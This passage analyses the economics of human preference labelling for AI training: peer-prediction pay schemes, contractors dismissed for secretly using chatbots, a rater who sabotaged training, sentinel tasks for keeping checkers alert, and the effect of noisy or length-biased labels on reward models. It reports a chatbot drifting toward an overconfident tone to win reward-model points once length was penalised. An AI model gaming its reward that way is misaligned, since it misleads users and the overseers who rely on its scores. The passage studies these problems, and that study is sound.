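If Hana guesses, Gita also earns zero on average, even if she rates carefully. Everyone guessing is therefore still a stable outcome, but an unattractive one. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no stable outcome pays more than the one in which everybody takes full care and reports honestly. If there is any chance, however small, that each item has a trustworthy rater, then full care and honest reporting is essentially the only stable outcome.

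The proof assumes that each item has a true answer and that careful raters find it more often than not. These assumptions fit identifying abusive comments better than judging matters of taste. A careful rater whose community dislikes the jokes that most people enjoy would often disagree with her colleagues, so her average pay for honest work could fall below zero, and she would earn more by guessing.

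### The peer truth serum

A different remedy is to pay more for agreement on rare answers. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) call their version the peer truth serum. A rater whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague gets a bonus of k/R, where k is a constant and R is the share of earlier answers that were the same as hers.

To see why this might be needed, suppose raters label both abusive and harmless comments correctly only 70% of the time, and 20% of comments are abusive. They will label 38% of comments as abusive. A rater who believes a comment is abusive should expect a colleague to agree 45% of the time. If every match pays $1, she earns an average of 45 cents by answering honestly and 55 cents by answering "harmless". Under the serum, with k set at 38 cents, a match on "abusive" pays $1 and a match on "harmless"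 pays 61 cents. She still earns an average of 45 cents by answering honestly, but only 34 cents by answering "harmless".

Faltings and colleagues tested the idea on Mechanical Turk, where workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photo of a crowd. The right answer was 34. To create a bias, the researchers told some workers that such pictures contained 60 devices on average. They told others that the average was 34, or gave them no figure. The table shows how far each group's average answer was from the right one.

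| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat fee | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching a colleague | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

When workers had the misleading hint, the serum reduced the error from 5.63 to 0.80, a statistically significant improvement. Its advantage over an ordinary matching bonus was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The Bayesian Truth Serum did worst, although the researchers used the wording that had worked well for Shaw and colleagues. More than a quarter of the workers who saw it found the task difficult, compared with 9% of the others.

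The size of the serum's effect is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the flat-fee version with the misleading hint and a fee of one cent instead of five, the error was only 2.84, so the original baseline error may have been unusually large. They also simplified the payments to one cent for a match near the current average and six cents for a match anywhere else, which workers could easily have read as a sign that 60 was wrong. With the accurate hint, the serum made no significant difference. The experiment also measured bias in a group's average, which is weak evidence of whether each worker counted carefully.

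### Shortcuts that everyone can find

Both remedies deal with raters who favour a particular label. In a preference judgement, the labels are "first" and "second", and if the company shuffles the answers, each label is about equally common. The serum then pays the same for either label, so it becomes an ordinary matching bonus. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme still pays nothing to a rater who always clicks on the first answer, but it rewards raters who share a shortcut that depends on the answers themselves.

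Suppose everybody picks the longer answer. They always match on shared pairs, and their choices on unrelated pairs match half the time, so each rater averages 0.5 points with almost no effort. Careful raters who identify the better answer 90% of the time average 0.32. The proof by Dasgupta and Ghosh doesn't cover this case because their model assumes that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the item, but anyone can see at a glance which answer is longer.

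If the longer answer is the better one 60% of the time, a rater who takes the shortcut alone among careful colleagues averages only 0.08 points. But once more than about a third of her colleagues also take it, the shortcut earns her more points than careful reading, even before she counts the effort she saves. The advantage grows as more colleagues use it.

It isn't clear how often raters would reach that point. Faltings and colleagues note that crowd workers on the same task usually find it hard to coordinate. They also cite an experiment by Gao and others in which Mechanical Turk workers learned to agree on uninformative answers, though in a repeated game that took little effort. Length is an easier shortcut to converge on than an arbitrary label, because raters can each think of it on their own.

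A company can discourage raters from always picking the longer answer by adding gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse. A rater who used this shortcut would fail all of them, while a careful rater would pass nearly all. The company can do the same for other shortcuts, such as choosing the answer with more headings or the more confident tone, but only if it has thought of them.

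## Contractors who used AI to rate OpenAI's models

Raters can skip more of the work by using a chatbot than by picking the longer answer, because a chatbot can choose an answer and write the reasons for the choice. In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox based the report on internal documents and three anonymous contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor.

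OpenAI's Project Lily is an example of rating work that a contractor might hand over to a chatbot. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, a rater reads a real user's prompt, sums up what the user wants in one sentence and compares four answers. The rater must note at least three points on which the answers meet or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants, score each answer and justify her choice in writing.

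Contractors may not use AI to score answers or to tidy their writing, and the reviewers who check their work may not use it either, even for grammar or translation. If a chatbot picks the scores, OpenAI gets a model's opinion instead of the human judgement it paid for. But a rater who reads and scores all four answers herself, then asks a chatbot to tidy her sentences, has still supplied her own judgement. A blanket ban is simpler to enforce, but it means she can lose her job over help with her English that did the data no harm.

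Nobody has published a count of the dismissals. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", and that almost nothing else gets people removed as quickly. Some projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so dismissing even 1% would mean removing over 100 people. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in enforcement, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

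### A shortcut, sabotage and "hundreds of other people"

One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. This is ordinary moral hazard, in which the contractor wanted the wage for less effort and expected not to be caught.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they tried to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, since "hundreds of other people" were rating too. Cox doesn't say whether any of this person's work was for OpenAI.

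Choosing at random saves effort, but choosing the worst answer doesn't, because the rater has to read the answers to know which is worst. Sabotage also does more damage per rating than guessing. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer the first answer. If 10% of the pool guesses, the first answer gets 77% of the votes. If that 10% instead pick the answer they think is worse, the first answer gets 74%. The commitment level η is 0 for a guesser and −1 for a saboteur.

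A free-rider wants the shared result but leaves the work to others. This contractor didn't want a good model, so the remark about hundreds of other people doesn't describe free-riding, though it sounds similar. If anything, Olson's argument applies to the sabotage. Someone who hopes to make AI worse has to do all the work of finding the worst answer but has almost no effect alone, which may be why this contractor sometimes just guessed.

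The three motives call for different responses. With a bonus for quality, the person who took a shortcut might read the answers. The bonus might also sway a saboteur who cared more about the money than the protest, but a share of the model's profits would make little sense for someone who wants the model to fail. Smaller pools might help with true free-riders, but none of the four contractors was clearly one.

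### How many crowd workers use AI

Researchers have mostly measured AI use in written answers on crowd-work platforms. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise a text.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a newer test in July and August 2025. They paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and flagged anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer. In the standard five-minute version, they flagged under 10% of people on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

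These figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. They also include people who used it only to clean up their grammar. But the gap between the platforms is too large for a few misjudged cases to explain. All the participants had approval rates above 98%. Selecting workers by their records had worked well in the ferry game, but a good record on Mechanical Turk is now a weak predictor of whether a person will write her own answers.

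Asking people not to use AI may have helped. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who got this request. But they had flagged at most four out of 50 without it, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Neither study measured preference judgements. A rater who only has to click on an answer has less to gain from a chatbot than one who has to write a paragraph, so AI use is probably less common on comparisons that require no writing than on work like Project Lily's. Some companies ask for written reasons in the hope of seeing whether raters read the answers, but this also gives raters a reason to use a chatbot.

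### Who gains from finding bad work

Ratings for OpenAI pass through several parties. On Project Lily, the agency Crossing Hurdles recruits contractors and sends them to Mercor, which pays them. Other contractors then review their work. Google also buys ratings through outside firms. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report that names Accenture and, in the past, Appen among these firms.

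The recruiter's job ends once the contractor starts. Unless its fee depends on her performance, it gains nothing if someone later finds out that she used a chatbot to do the work.

Mercor's incentives are less obvious. Suppose it charges a client $70 an hour for a rater who earns $50 and works 20 hours a week. If it dismisses her and takes a week to replace her, it loses $400. It may also pay the $250 bonus that, according to Mint, it gives for referring new contractors. If the client brings in $1 million in profit a year, dismissing her makes financial sense if keeping her would raise the chance of losing that client by more than about one in 1,500. Apart from the bonus, these figures are invented, but they suggest that a staffing firm has good reason to remove a rater it knows is cheating.

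The firm has less reason to look for raters who cheat, since most of the people it checks will be honest. It has also already billed the client for a cheating rater's work, and the client might want its money back if the firm told it about the cheating. In its statement, Mercor promises to remove the person from the project but doesn't mention her earlier ratings.

Clients do leave staffing firms. Punto Informatico reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data leak. But a client can notice a leak much more easily than a few thousand careless ratings.

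A reviewer probably earns the same hourly wage whether she finds ten cases of AI use or none. She has some reason to look busy, which could lead her to report too many people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and she recognises 80 of them but wrongly suspects 5% of the 900 who don't. She then reports 125 people, 45 of whom did nothing wrong. If she repeated the check ten times and made her mistakes at random, about 40% of the honest raters would be falsely accused at least once. The firm can replace raters cheaply, so they bear most of the harm from her mistakes.

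Firms also differ in how willing they are to look for AI use by their workers. HuffPost Greece summarises *New Scientist* interviews with people who train AI, including a man the article calls Bob. He used AI on the job against the rules and was then promoted to a post in which he had to catch others doing it. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

OpenAI gains the most from better ratings and is furthest from the people who give them. It can forbid AI use and have its suppliers enforce the ban, but it's much harder to write an enforceable rule against carelessness. A rater who clicks at random provides less information than one who copies a good chatbot's choices. Yet if AI use really is almost the only thing that gets people removed quickly, the rater who clicks at random is less likely to be removed. The firms are enforcing the rule they can, which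 only partly overlaps with what makes a rating useful.

Buyers don't always act even when they deal with workers directly. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests some of the others had missed them.

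Among the 44, 57% excluded such answers from their data and 14% included them without any special treatment. About 39% rejected the submissions, the same share blocked the workers, and 30% took no action. These researchers bear the cost of bad data themselves, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that the evidence against any one worker is unreliable and that dealing with suspect answers takes a lot of time. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

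### When the AI is nearly always right

Many projects allow AI and depend on it. The company's model suggests a label, and the rater's job is to check and correct it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why paying for this checking becomes harder as the model improves, a problem they called the human–AI contracting paradox.

Suppose checking a suggestion takes effort that the rater values at c, and that the AI is wrong with probability ε. She gets a bonus b for each correct answer. If the AI is right, she earns the bonus whether she checks or not. Checking helps her only when the AI is wrong, so it raises her expected pay by ε × b. She will check if

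ε × b ≥ c, or b ≥ c/ε

If c is 50 cents, the bonus has to be at least $2.50 when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and at least $25 when it is wrong 2% of the time.

Nearly all of the $25 bonus is wasted, because a rater who accepts every suggestion still gets it on 98% of tasks, or $24.50 per task on average. Only the other 50 cents rewards her for checking. The company could in theory charge her $24.50 in advance for each task, but few raters would agree to pay to work.

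Because of the paradox, checking can leave a company worse off even when a check is worth more than the effort it takes. Suppose a checker finds every mistake, and the company would otherwise use the AI's answers as they are. Each mistake that gets through costs the company L. A check saves ε × L on average and takes 50 cents' worth of effort (c), so it is worthwhile if L is greater than c/ε. But the company has to pay c/ε for each check, so it will do so only if L is greater than c/ε².

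| AI error rate | Bonus needed | Checking is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than | The company gains by paying for it if a mistake costs more than |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 2% | $25 | $25 | $1,250 |
| 0.2% | $250 | $250 | $125,000 |

At a 2% error rate, a company whose mistakes cost $500 each would therefore skip checks that are worth $10 and take 50 cents of effort. This under-monitoring can happen even if nobody is short-sighted.

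According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, relying on it entirely and accepting the occasional failure, or choosing a less reliable model that keeps people alert. The paper recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know where to look. If all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, the error rate there is 20% instead of 2%, and a bonus of $2.50 on those tasks is enough.

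An experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) supports the premise that people try less hard when the AI seems reliable. Participants checked facts online with the help of AI predictions, and put in less effort when the prediction was confident. But they also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Real checkers therefore differ somewhat from those in the model, who accept every suggestion unless somebody pays them to look.

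The same arithmetic applies to a rater who secretly uses her own chatbot. If the chatbot gives the expected answer 98% of the time, she earns almost nothing extra by doing the reading herself. Her results on gold questions that 98% of careful raters get right also won't distinguish her from those raters.

### Paying for mistakes the company planted

A bonus for each correct answer is a costly way to reward checking, but bundling answers can reduce the cost. Suppose a rater gets paid only if all 100 of her answers are correct. If 2% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, she has a 13% chance of being paid if she accepts them all. Checking all 100 takes $50 worth of effort, and a payment of $58 is enough to get her to do it. That is 58 cents a task, compared with $25 for individual bonuses. However, she must never make a mistake when checking, and the required payment still rises as the AI improves.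 At an error rate of 0.02%, it is about $25 a task.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that this is a general problem. For a fixed number of tasks, any payment that depends only on the accuracy of the answers must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof covers bonuses with a pass mark, random spot checks and pay for agreeing with other raters. It assumes the company can't fine anyone.

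Their remedy is to plant errors. On a small share of tasks, ρ, the company already knows the right answer and shows the rater a wrong suggestion on purpose. She gets a bonus only for correcting one of these, which they call sentinel tasks. She can't tell in advance which tasks they are, so checking any task earns her ρ × b on average, and she will check if

b ≥ c/ρ

The required bonus doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, the bonus has to be $10. The company pays it on one task in 20 to a rater who checks every task, for an average of 50 cents a task, which equals the cost of her effort. A rater who accepts every suggestion never earns a bonus. The company also has to prepare the sentinels, and it learns nothing new from their labels.

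By planting mistakes, the company makes its AI look less reliable, much like the manager who prefers a worse model to keep people alert. Unlike the manager, the company knows where these mistakes are and can keep them out of the data.

Yin, Su and Li propose altering the model's suggestions or reusing old mistakes that people have already corrected. Old mistakes look like real ones, which helps because a rater who learns to spot crude errors will stop looking for subtle ones. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, participants caught most wrong digits but missed most of the mistakes that required knowing the accounting rules. A company that planted only wrong digits would have paid most of those bonuses without learning whether anybody could find the harder mistakes.

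They tested the scheme on two existing datasets, one of Americans' views on political messages and one on the structure of proteins. It reached the same statistical precision for about 80% less money on the first and 70% less on the second. It also improved the choice of items sent to raters, so the planted errors don't account for all of the saving. The raters were simulated, on the assumption that they knew the bonus, the share of sentinels and exactly how much their effort would improve their accuracy, and that they always chose the most profitable level of effort.

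The scheme would help less with contractors who use AI in secret, because OpenAI controls only the suggestions in its own tools, not those in a chatbot that a rater opens herself. Yin, Su and Li propose instead choosing tasks that the AI is likely to get wrong. The company then has to guess which model the rater uses, and such tasks become scarcer as models improve. The company also needs the right answers, which it can prepare for an emissions figure but often not for a choice between two decent replies.

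### Pay, deadlines and projects that vanish

Data workers often blame the job for their use of AI. A woman whom HuffPost Greece calls Alice said that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. Instead, she said, they pay struggling people starvation wages and let them go when projects end without warning. Another worker, Carol, first used AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through a chatbot.

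Survey evidence suggests that such conditions are common. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. At that wage, someone who waits for eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones earns less than $12 an hour. A union helped run the survey and has an interest in publicising bad conditions, but other accounts are consistent with it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that some of Outlier's British job advertisements offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, and that the rate for onboarding could be lower still.

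Some of these conditions would produce bad ratings even from people who wanted to do well. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. If reading four answers takes 12 minutes and the company allows eight, the rater can work unpaid, skim or use a chatbot. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Their mistakes may come from a lack of knowledge, and a chatbot might even improve some of their labels. If the company dismissed these workers, their replacements would have the same deadlines and training.

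Job insecurity weakens a rater's incentive to read carefully. In the earlier example, a rater with $50 of current pay and $350 of future work at stake had reason to do so if there was a 10% chance of getting caught otherwise. If she thinks there is a 50% chance the project will end before she gets that future work, she has only $225 at stake on average, and the chance of getting caught has to be about 18%.

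Raters have good reason to expect little. Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that Mercor told thousands of contractors in November 2025 that a project called Musen was ending. Shortly afterwards, they received offers to join a new project for $16 an hour, down from $21. Treating contractors this way saves a firm money on wages, but it also weakens the firm's power to keep them honest.

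Low pay doesn't fully explain the use of AI. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the five-minute survey on both platforms, and people on Mechanical Turk were still about ten times as likely to use AI. The two groups may differ in how much they need the money, how they see the work or what they think others are doing. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that could separate these explanations by randomly assigning raters on one project to different wages and deadlines while keeping the checks the same.

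Some of OpenAI's raters are also well paid. A Project Lily reviewer in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour, over three times the median in the union's survey. It isn't known whether any of the dismissed contractors earned as much. If they did, poverty wages can't have been their reason for using AI, and someone working 20 hours a week risked losing $1,000 a week in income.

They also had little to gain by finishing sooner. Mercor pays its contractors by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). A chatbot saves a rater effort and boredom but earns her nothing extra, unless she has a deadline, has a second job or bills for hours she didn't work. A higher wage gives her more to lose if she is dismissed, but the reading is still tedious. The Project Lily reviewer called the work "very rote" and, according to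 Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Even at $50 an hour, raters take less care when careful reading doesn't reliably lead to the answer a reviewer will accept.

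## What careless labels do to the trained model

A large pool of raters offsets random mistakes fairly well if the company buys enough labels, but it doesn't offset mistakes that many raters make in the same direction. One of the contractors who spoke to Cox doubted that bad ratings did much harm, because hundreds of other people were rating too. If that were true for every kind of mistake, a company with a big enough pool could tolerate a lot of careless work and save most of what it spends on checks.

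### Why large numbers help

Suppose five raters judge the same pair of answers. Each is right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five raters err independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that people err independently and each is right more than half the time.

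These raters could be quite careless. On pairs where all careful readers agree, a rater with a commitment level (η) of 0.6 guesses 40% of the time and is still right 80% of the time. A majority of five such raters would be wrong on only 6% of these pairs.

Companies often pay for just one label per pair, so they can't take a majority vote. Many of the random errors still cancel out in training, because the reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs. But guesses weaken the signal. If a share p of careful people prefer the first answer, and only a share η of labels are careful, the answer's lead over an even split falls from p − ½ to η(p − ½). The random error in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the company needs about 1/η² times as many labels to be equally certain of the smaller lead. That is twice as many at η = 0.7, four times as many at 0.5 and 11 times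 as many at 0.3. The formula is most accurate when opinion is nearly even. If careful people split 75–25, a pool with η = 0.7 needs 2.4 times as many labels.

A result by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, leads to the same rule. They studied a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for data in which a fraction ε of the labels point the wrong way. In a simplified model, they proved that its error is at most of the order of

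1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of quantities the model has to learn. Half of all guesses are wrong, so ε = (1 − η)/2 and 1 − 2ε is simply η. Keeping this limit on the error constant again takes 1/η² times as many labels.

A company can therefore treat random carelessness as an added cost. If it pays 50 cents a label to a pool with η = 0.7, it spends about $1.02 to get as much information as one careful label provides, so it would gain by paying any price below that for a fully careful label. At η = 0.9, the equivalent price is 62 cents, so checks that cost more than 12 cents a label aren't worth it.

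### When raters take the same shortcut

Averaging stops working if raters all pick the longer answer whenever they don't read a pair. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and anyone who reads a pair identifies the better answer. Each rater decides independently which pairs to read.

| Pairs each rater reads | What she does on the rest | One rater is right | Majority of five | Majority of a huge pool |
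|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | flips a coin | 80% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | picks the longer answer | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | picks the longer answer | 76% | 73% | 60% |

In the last row, adding raters makes the result worse. When the shorter answer is better, 60% of the raters pick the longer one, so a large pool will almost certainly vote for the wrong answer. Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot can cause the same problem.

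Labeling more pairs doesn't help either, because it only gives the reward model stronger evidence that people like long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many scoring rules can explain the same preferences, however large the dataset.

A company that knows about the shortcut can try to correct for it in training. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model and deducted points for length. The answers got shorter, but the chatbot became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the deduction, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Apparently the reward model also gave higher scores to a confident tone, and the chatbot shifted toward that tone once longer answers no longer scored higher. They tested only one small chatbot with one reward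 model, but they also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a similar side effect.

Removing the effect of length altogether could also discard honest judgements. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer detailed answers, which are naturally longer.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives some evidence that quantity can't always replace quality. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved the reward model, while 290,000 pairs selected with the help of human checks were enough for a fairly small model to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. If random guessing had been the only problem, the 12 million pairs would have been worth about a million careful labels even at η = 0.3. They probably contained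 shared errors or gave the model little new information. The comparison doesn't isolate careless rating, since "unchecked" pairs can be poor for many reasons.

### Experiments with damaged labels

Researchers usually test the effect of noise by reversing a random share of the labels in an existing dataset. Reversing 20% of labels does the same damage as having raters guess on 40% of them, because half the guesses would be right by chance.

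Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts and continue conversations, with 5% to 50% of the preference labels wrong. A larger model supplied the "true" preferences and judged how often the trained model's answers beat those the same model gave before preference training.

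When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, which corresponds to guessing on 90% of pairs, but made it worse at 50%. T5-Large is tiny by current standards, but newer experiments on reward models show a similar slow decline followed by collapse.

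*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed labels in HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic released. The table converts Wu's reversals into the equivalent share of guesses and gives the results for the smaller of two reward models (86 million parameters).

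| Share of labels that are guesses | Experiment | Accuracy lost |
|---:|---|---:|
| 20% | Wu | 0.9 points |
| 25% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 3.9 points |
| 40% | Wu | 2.5 points |
| 50% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 8.6 points |
| 60% | Wu | 4.5 points |
| 75% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 12.1 points |
| 100% | Wu | 17.4 points |
| 100% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 31.1 points |

Wu argues that measuring accuracy misses most of the damage. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a model with two billion parameters, it halved at 33%. However, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that wrong labels will shrink this gap even if the model still ranks every pair correctly. If 95% of careful people prefer an answer, the ideal gap is 2.94 points. With 16% of labels reversed, only 81% of the recorded votes favour that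 answer, and the ideal gap falls to 1.42.

A company can partly make up for smaller gaps between scores by lowering the penalty that chatbot training normally includes for straying too far from the starting model, since shrinking all the scores has the same effect as raising that penalty.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit, measured with the undamaged reward model, shrank as the share of wrong labels rose and disappeared at 50%. But every damaged model's scores for its own picks rose with the number of answers, so a company that looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

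It's less clear whether mistakes on close pairs do extra harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the models lost almost all their signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. But Gao and colleagues found that noise concentrated on close pairs was about as harmful as uniform noise. Wu's test is harsher than real carelessness, because a rater who guesses on close pairs gets only half of them wrong.

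Training a chatbot directly on the pairs may be more fragile. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO and a related method performed rapidly worse as the share of wrong labels rose. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer one explanation for such differences. They proved that when the examples are clearly distinct and plentiful, the error rate can stay near zero until almost half the labels are wrong. When the examples are harder to tell apart, many more labels are needed. Their tests on Llama-3.1-8B fitted this pattern, though the tests used simple statements about a model's personality instead of long answers.

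Experiments on mathematical reasoning, where the training signal is whether an answer is correct, have given conflicting results on how much noise is tolerable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test after training with the signal reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the signal reversed on 30%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise. But training entirely on wrong answers lowered accuracy on the same maths test by only 8.6%. Most of the model's score must therefore have come from something other than correct labels, so a small loss in such an experiment is weak evidence that careless labelling is harmless.

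### What a published noise rate measures

Researchers often cite noise rates above 20% in preference data. Liu and colleagues cite four works for this, but in Gao and colleagues' table of published rates, the figures from those works are for reward models and AI judges, not human raters. They therefore don't show that raters guess on a fifth of the pairs. The table's only figure for people comes from one benchmark, where 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were noisy.

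The rate at which two raters disagree is weak evidence of how careful they are. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, each could be guessing on 23% of the pairs while careful readers would agree on all of them. The same rate could also arise if both raters read everything and careful opinion splits 89–11 on each pair.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why raters disagreed in two datasets. Raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as the level of detail, the difficulty of the text or an unclear prompt. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) therefore attributes under 25% of disagreements to pure rater error.

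That figure doesn't measure carelessness, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons for disagreement from the prompts and answers and couldn't see whether the raters had read them. In one example, a person asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and gets answers of 356 and 53 words. If one rater prefers the short answer and another picks the long one at random, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

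Choosing better-qualified raters doesn't remove the disagreement. MultiPref also has labels from screened experts, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. The experts and the crowd workers often differed on individual items, but both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. This supports pooling labels to compare models, where individual differences can cancel out as random votes do on Arena.

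Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between answers and then explain some of their choices. The page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice 200 times, and they noticed only 18 times. In 71 cases, the explanation was too vague to match either answer. Some of these people may have had weak preferences, while others may not have read closely.

### What training methods can repair

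Noise-tolerant training can correct for random mistakes if the company knows how common they are. Chowdhury and colleagues' method trains on each label with extra weight and on its opposite with a small negative weight. If 15% of labels are wrong, the weights are 0.85/0.7 = 1.21 and −0.15/0.7 = −0.21. On average, this cancels the effect of the wrong labels, but it can't recover the information missing from guesses, so the upper limit on the method's error still grows with noise. The method also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that when 10% to 30% of the labels on safety comparisons were wrong, uniform corrections of this kind slowed the damage but didn't prevent it.

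Other methods judge each pair separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each label with what the half-trained chatbot already seems to prefer. It trains on labels that look right, reverses those that look wrong and reduces the effect of those that look like ties. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it won 67% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% of its own training labels reversed, it still won 62%, while a uniform correction fell to 27%. These figures come from 80 questions, so differences of about five points could be chance. On another test, the method lost to ordinary DPO even with no added noise.

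Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong if the chatbot and the model it started from share systematic errors. If most raters pick the longer answer, the chatbot soon learns to prefer it too. The method could then wrongly change the labels of the few people who read both answers.

Filtering has similar limits. Gao and colleagues removed the pairs with small score gaps, where honest mistakes are most common. This improved the trained model even though it discarded more than half the data, but it didn't help with purely random noise. When a rater guesses on easy and hard pairs alike, the share of wrong labels is just as large among the pairs that remain. The filter also used the "true" scores, which a real company doesn't have.

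Removing careless raters instead of doubtful pairs requires a cut-off. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' inconsistency varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Any cut-off will therefore drop some useful raters or keep some poor ones.

### How many raters to put on each item

Paying several raters to judge the same pair corrects random mistakes, but it leaves less money for new pairs. Suppose a company can buy 10,000 labels from raters who are right 80% of the time. By the 1/η² rule, labelling 10,000 pairs once each is worth about 3,600 fully careful labels. Labelling 2,000 pairs five times each and keeping the majority label is worth about 1,560.

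*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) likewise found that it's better to label many examples once if the raters are good enough and examples are cheap. Repeat labels matter more when the labels are poor or new examples are scarce. *ActiveLab* (2023) concluded that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. A company also needs repeat labels for a test set, where each item should have a reliable answer.

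Labelling projects can skip some repeat labels. *Minority Reports* (2025) predicted when an image labeller would disagree with the majority and cancelled those assignments. In simulations, this avoided 35% of the repeat labels and hardly changed the majority labels. But the study measured agreement with the original majority, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake that most labellers shared.

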